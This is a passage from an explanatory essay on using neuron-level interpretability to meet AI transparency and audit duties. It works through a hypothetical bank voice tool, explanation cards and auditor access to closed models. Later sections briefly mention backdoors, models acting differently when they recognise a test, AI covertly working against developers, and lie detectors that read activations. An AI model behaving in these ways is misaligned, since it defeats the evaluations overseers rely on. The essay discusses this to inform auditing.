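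A trial of neuron explanations should therefore include cases that the model gets wrong. One group of dermatologists could see only the classifier's answer, while another could also see which neurons contributed most to it, including any that respond to plasters. The researchers could then count how often each group rejected wrong answers and how often it rejected right ones.

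## Which transparency duties can neuron explanations meet?

Neuron explanations are most useful to providers who must tell deployers about a system's weaknesses, and to auditors who already suspect a particular fault. They are much less useful to the affected person, who usually needs simpler facts, such as which data the company used and what rule it applied. None of the legal duties requires a company to examine neurons, so doing so is worthwhile only if it improves an explanation or uncovers something that ordinary tests would miss.

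### What each recipient could use

| Recipient | Duty or procedure | What a neuron finding could add | What else the recipient needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | AI Act, Article 13 | A documented limitation, such as "ratings rise on noisy phone lines" | The size of the effect on real calls |
| Affected person | AI Act, Article 86, and GDPR, Article 15 | Support for a reason given for one decision | The data, the rule and the part that people played |
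| Auditor or regulator | Conformity assessment and market surveillance | Evidence for or against a suspected mechanism | Access to the model, and tests that the provider didn't choose |

A deployer can act on a neuron finding without being told about neurons. Hospital staff using Dreyer and colleagues' skin-cancer classifier, for example, would only need to know to remove any plaster before photographing a lesion. The provider can use edited photos to confirm that plasters cause a problem, so the warning doesn't depend on a perfect description of the neurons.

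The reason given for a single decision must meet a higher standard, because it has to be true of the affected person's case. The provider has to identify the neurons that affected the result, describe them correctly, and word the description so that a layperson understands it as intended. If each step succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, all three would succeed only about half the time.

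An auditor can start from a specific suspicion, for example that a voice tool reacts to accents. Testing it takes far less work than explaining the whole model, and a positive result can be convincing even if most neurons remain unexplained.

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) also sort results by audience. They think experts such as doctors need explanations in terms of their own field, end users need a general reason in human terms, and auditors and policymakers need summaries of the whole system. A list of neurons is none of these, so somebody has to translate it.

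### A bank that blocks a payment

Suppose a customer phones her bank to send €4,000 to a builder she hasn't paid before. To protect customers under pressure from fraudsters, the bank uses a tool, based on a model such as Qwen2.5-Omni, that rates how distressed callers sound on a scale from 0 to 1. The bank's system blocks any phone payment of more than €1,000 to a new payee if the rating is above 0.65. The customer has a cold and her voice is hoarse. The tool rates her at 0.72, so the system blocks the payment.

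She asks why. The provider has a list of 2,652 "distress" neurons, which it selected much as Zhao and colleagues selected neurons for anger and sadness. It reruns her call with those neurons set to zero, and the rating falls to 0.48. When it sets the same number of equally active neurons to zero instead, the rating is 0.70.

This would be good evidence that the rating depended on the selected neurons, but it wouldn't show that she was distressed. The provider chose the neurons by comparing distressed recordings with calm ones, and the distressed speakers may also have been hoarser. If so, the list would include neurons that respond to hoarseness, and the test would give the same result. The list may also work better for some callers than others, since Zhao and colleagues found that emotion neurons differ a good deal between languages.

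| Question | Answer from the neurons | Answer from ordinary records |
|---|---|---|
| Which data did the bank use? | The sound of the call affected the rating | The recording, the amount and the payee's status |
| What rule blocked the payment? | None | New payee, more than €1,000, rating above 0.65 |
| How close was the result? | The rating falls to 0.48 without the group | 0.72 against a limit of 0.65 |
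| Did an employee check it? | None | No |
| Was she distressed? | None that is reliable | None, but an employee could phone and ask |
| Does the tool mistake colds for distress? | Perhaps, if someone tests the neurons on hoarse, calm voices | Perhaps, if someone compares ratings of the same people with and without a cold |

The right-hand column contains most of what the customer needs. The bank can tell her that no employee reviewed the block, and that the payment would have gone through if she had paid the builder before or if the tool had rated her voice at 0.65 or lower. That comes close to the "procedure and principles actually applied" that the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment requires. She can reply that she has a cold and send the builder's invoice. The records don't show why the tool rated her voice as distressed, and analyzing its neurons can't yet show this reliably either. A call from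 an employee would help her more than a better analysis of the model.

The neurons are more useful to the bank. If the provider notices that some of them activate on hoarse voices, it can record 200 calm people with colds, then record the same people after they recover. Suppose 18% of the recordings made during colds get a rating above 0.65, compared with 6% of the others. The provider should put those figures in the instructions for use. The bank could then act on the figures, rather than on the neurons themselves, by having an employee listen before the system blocks anything.

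A regulator would probably begin with the outcomes. If only 30 of 1,000 blocked payments turned out to involve fraud, 97% of the blocks were wrong, whatever the neurons respond to. Neuron evidence becomes relevant when the regulator wants to know why one group of callers has more payments wrongly blocked than another, or whether the provider's correction has removed the cause.

### Explanation cards

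A correct explanation can still lead someone to a false conclusion. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account. A bank refuses her a loan and suggests raising the balance to $14,000. She will naturally assume that a higher balance would also work, and that the advice will still hold in two years, when she has saved the money and is 34. If the bank's model is complicated, both assumptions may be false, and she has no way of finding out.

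An explanation card includes how far the explanation holds. Günther and colleagues made one for a decision tree trained on German credit data. The card's advice to a refused applicant is to open a savings account and deposit 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, any larger amount would also work, as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account. Housing and other loans make no difference, but a change of job might change the result.

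The mathematics behind the card is fairly simple. Let *f* be the model's score and *t* the score needed for approval. The suggested change leads to a new set of data, *c*, which is stable if there are lower limits *l* and upper limits *u* around it such that:

f(x) ≥ t for every x between l and u

Günther and colleagues prove that a suggestion is uninformative about the model if it is not stable in this sense and would also fail for applicants with nearly identical data. A stable suggestion can still be useless if the limits are very narrow, so the card has to state those limits.

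They also designed a card for doctors who use SHAP, a popular method that uses Shapley values to divide a prediction among the inputs. A doctor might see that age has higher SHAP values in older patients and conclude that the predicted risk of heart disease rises with age. In one of their examples, a patient's predicted risk fell when they raised only the age. The card therefore shows how much the prediction changes when age alone changes, for the patient and the 50 most similar cases. If the results vary widely, the doctor knows not to rely on the SHAP values.

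The main advantage of these cards is that they make the provider, who can run such tests, responsible for saying what a reader may conclude. Günther and colleagues suggest using them to meet parts of Article 13 and as material for a deployer's explanation under Article 86. But they haven't yet tested whether the cards prevent misunderstandings, and the cards cover only tabular data, where every input has a name.

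The bank's rule would fit on such a card, where the customer could read that a payment of €1,000 or less would have gone through regardless of how she sounded. Her voice is harder to describe this way, because four seconds of sound at 16,000 samples per second consist of 64,000 numbers, and limits for each would mean nothing to her. A card for neurons could instead list the languages in which the provider tested the description, how often it was wrong, and whether anyone ran the deactivation test on this call.

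### Guidelines for checking the explanation itself

A regulator who receives a neuron analysis also has to decide whether to believe it. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour in a neural network. A third paper found that both were partly right but had used methods that made their results impossible to compare.

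Lan and colleagues want researchers to agree on guidelines for auditing such studies. Their example is a study of a model that flags possible heart attacks from short descriptions of patients. The study's central claim is that it has found the components responsible. The auditors obtain the exact model, code and data, check the altered descriptions, and reproduce the main results. But the study measured only the probability of the answer "urgent". When the auditors instead measure the difference between the logits of "urgent" and "non-urgent", several components have no effect or the opposite effect, so the central claim fails.

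For example, suppose the model can answer "urgent", "non-urgent" or "unclear", with logits of 1, 1.5 and 2. The probability of "urgent" is 19%. If a component lowers the logit of "unclear" to 0 and changes nothing else, the probability of "urgent" rises to 33%, but the logit of "non-urgent" is still 0.5 higher. The component only makes the model less likely to answer "unclear", but the increased probability of "urgent" makes it look important for recognising emergencies.

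Other guidelines in the paper are easier to apply. Researchers should test an explanation on random or complete data and report the failures. They should also run the same method on a model with random weights to see whether it finds "explanations" there too, and retrain a sparse autoencoder several times to see which features reappear. The guidelines are meant to develop on an open platform, so far only proposed, where researchers would post replications, criticisms and negative results. The platform would need many volunteers. Lan and colleagues also warn against treating a passed checklist as proof.

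### Access to closed models

These methods need a model's weights and activations. The emotion studies used downloadable models with roughly 7 to 12 billion parameters. The strongest systems are closed, and most outsiders see only their outputs. Orgad and colleagues call this a basic tension, since researchers often justify interpretability by the risks of models they can't inspect.

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) distinguishes three typical levels of access. The model's owner has access to everything, including weights and training data. A company that deploys someone else's model has the logs, prompts and settings. An outside regulator starts with inputs and outputs and needs the owner's cooperation to get more. In the payment case, only the provider could examine the neurons. The regulator could download the original Qwen2.5-Omni, but if the provider had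 trained it further, the regulator would need that version.

According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), internal teams also miss faults, because outside researchers and users often observe ones that never occur in controlled tests. But outsiders depend on the developer's goodwill to examine the internals of the most advanced models, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls such access "highly limited". Developers have some reason to be careful. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains that full access allows the most accurate evaluations, but activations and gradients can also help an outsider reconstruct parts of the model. The developer can reduce this risk by keeping the weights on its own servers or inviting the evaluators to its offices. An auditor could then send in recordings and receive the activations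 of chosen neurons without receiving a copy of the model.

Access began to widen in late 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that these agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Both companies' arrangements concern the dangers of the most powerful models, so they don't directly help a regulator investigating a bank's voice tool.

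### What an outside auditor could verify

Seeing inside a model helps an auditor more with some questions than with others. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small networks as auditors and varied their size, how much of the model they could see and how many queries they could make.

In one task, the auditor estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. Seeing the hidden layers reduced the average error by 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the auditor's network was large enough. The classifiers were tiny, with five inputs, but the result should hold more widely because the gap is a property of the outputs. A regulator who wants to know whether the bank's tool gives higher ratings to callers with foreign accents should ask for more test calls before asking for activations.

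The results differed when the developer answered dishonestly, sometimes reporting the classifier's response to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. Auditors who saw only the predicted class did no better than chance, however many queries they made. Access to the raw score raised the AUC by 0.08 on average, access to the last hidden layer by a further 0.06 and access to the first hidden layer by 0.05. Internal access is therefore useful if an auditor doubts that the provider is testing the system honestly.

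Goyal and colleagues also trained detectors to recognise lies by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Activations from a layer near the output raised the AUC by 0.13 on average, and deeper layers added almost nothing. But the detectors scored 0.99 on the type of lie they had learned from and only 0.67 on new types. Access to the inside didn't protect the auditors against faults they hadn't prepared for. (The detectors read whole layers and describe no individual neurons, so these results concern the value of access, not the quality of neuron descriptions.)

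The absence of a mechanism is the hardest thing to verify. An auditor can show that the voice tool reacts to accents by finding one group of neurons whose deactivation clearly shrinks the difference between callers, but to show that it doesn't, she would have to rule out every group that might carry information about accents. Dreyer and colleagues' skin-cancer classifier still relied on plasters after they deleted the neurons they had labelled. Orgad and colleagues, who want interpretability to play a bigger part in regulation, concede that verifying the absence of dangerous mechanisms is "largely unsolved", even for open models.

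Neither neuron studies nor outside tests can prove that a model lacks a fault, but outside tests can put an upper bound on how often the fault occurs, which neuron studies can't yet do. For example, if none of 300 randomly chosen calls shows the fault, an auditor can be about 95% confident that it affects fewer than 1% of such calls.

### How a provider could choose a favourable explanation

The provider normally chooses the recordings, the ranking method and the neurons it describes. These choices can change the result completely. The table shows how many percentage points Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on the matching emotion changed when Zhao and colleagues deactivated neurons chosen by different methods. They tested this on three collections of recordings.

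| Ranking | Actors (IEMOCAP) | Television (MELD) | Podcasts (MSP-Podcast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | −13.5 | −19.6 | −7.4 |
| Mean deviation | −12.9 | −16.9 | −9.5 |
| Frequency | −9.0 | −4.9 | −9.0 |
| Entropy | −0.3 | +1.9 | +1.5 |
| Random | −0.3 | +0.9 | +0.4 |

Without falsifying anything, a provider could deny that its tool has emotion neurons by reporting the entropy row, where the loss is no greater than for random neurons. It could also advertise a clear explanation by reporting the 19.6 points from television speech. In the payment case, the provider could describe the neurons that respond to a trembling voice and leave out those that respond to a hoarse one.

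Providers could reduce this risk by fixing the method in advance and disclosing every result, and auditors could reduce it by choosing their own recordings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) goes further and proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which outsiders then try to verify or falsify and report on publicly. The proposal concerns AI systems that might covertly work against their developers, but it would also suit a voice tool. The claim that the tool "listens for signs of distress" is too vague to test, but an auditor could test a claim that a bad line raises the rating by less than 0.05.

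Public reporting works only if the auditor is free to publish. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators may publish, and both companies choose who evaluates them. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had already worked with decide for themselves what to publish. It reserves the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI denied seeking approval of whole reports, but said that it redacts confidential information. A neuron explanation is likely to contain a lot of confidential information. The private review by a court or authority that the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment allows would protect a customer better, because the company wouldn't decide what to hide.

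### Is the internal evidence worth having?

Supporters argue that outside testing finds only the faults that testers think of, and often doesn't explain them. Orgad and colleagues ask whether anyone could find a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, by testing inputs and outputs alone. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this among the limits of testing only the finished model, though Apollo evaluates models itself and stands to gain from deeper access. The bank's tool is a more ordinary example. If the testers didn't think of colds, they wouldn't have recorded anyone who had one, but someone studying the neurons might have come across the hoarse voices by accident.

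Sceptics answer that most recipients can't use what researchers find. Even Orgad and colleagues accept much of this. They note that an explanation can match the model and still be unusable, that explanations don't reliably improve people's performance, and that prompting or further training often steers language models better than interpretability methods do. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers drew criticism from at least one reviewer for not being actionable enough.

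They propose judging a finding by whether it leads to a decision that people wouldn't otherwise have made, and comparing it with simpler methods. For the bank's tool, one team could look for faults by studying neurons while another spent the same money on recording a wider range of callers. If the second team found the problem with colds sooner, the provider would have little reason to pay for the neuron analysis.

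This comparison seems fair for deployers and auditors, who can have experts check the results. The sceptics have a stronger case about the customer. If the bank wrote to tell her that 2,652 neurons contributed to her rating, she would find that hard to dispute, and she might believe the bank had good grounds for blocking the payment even though she only had a cold.
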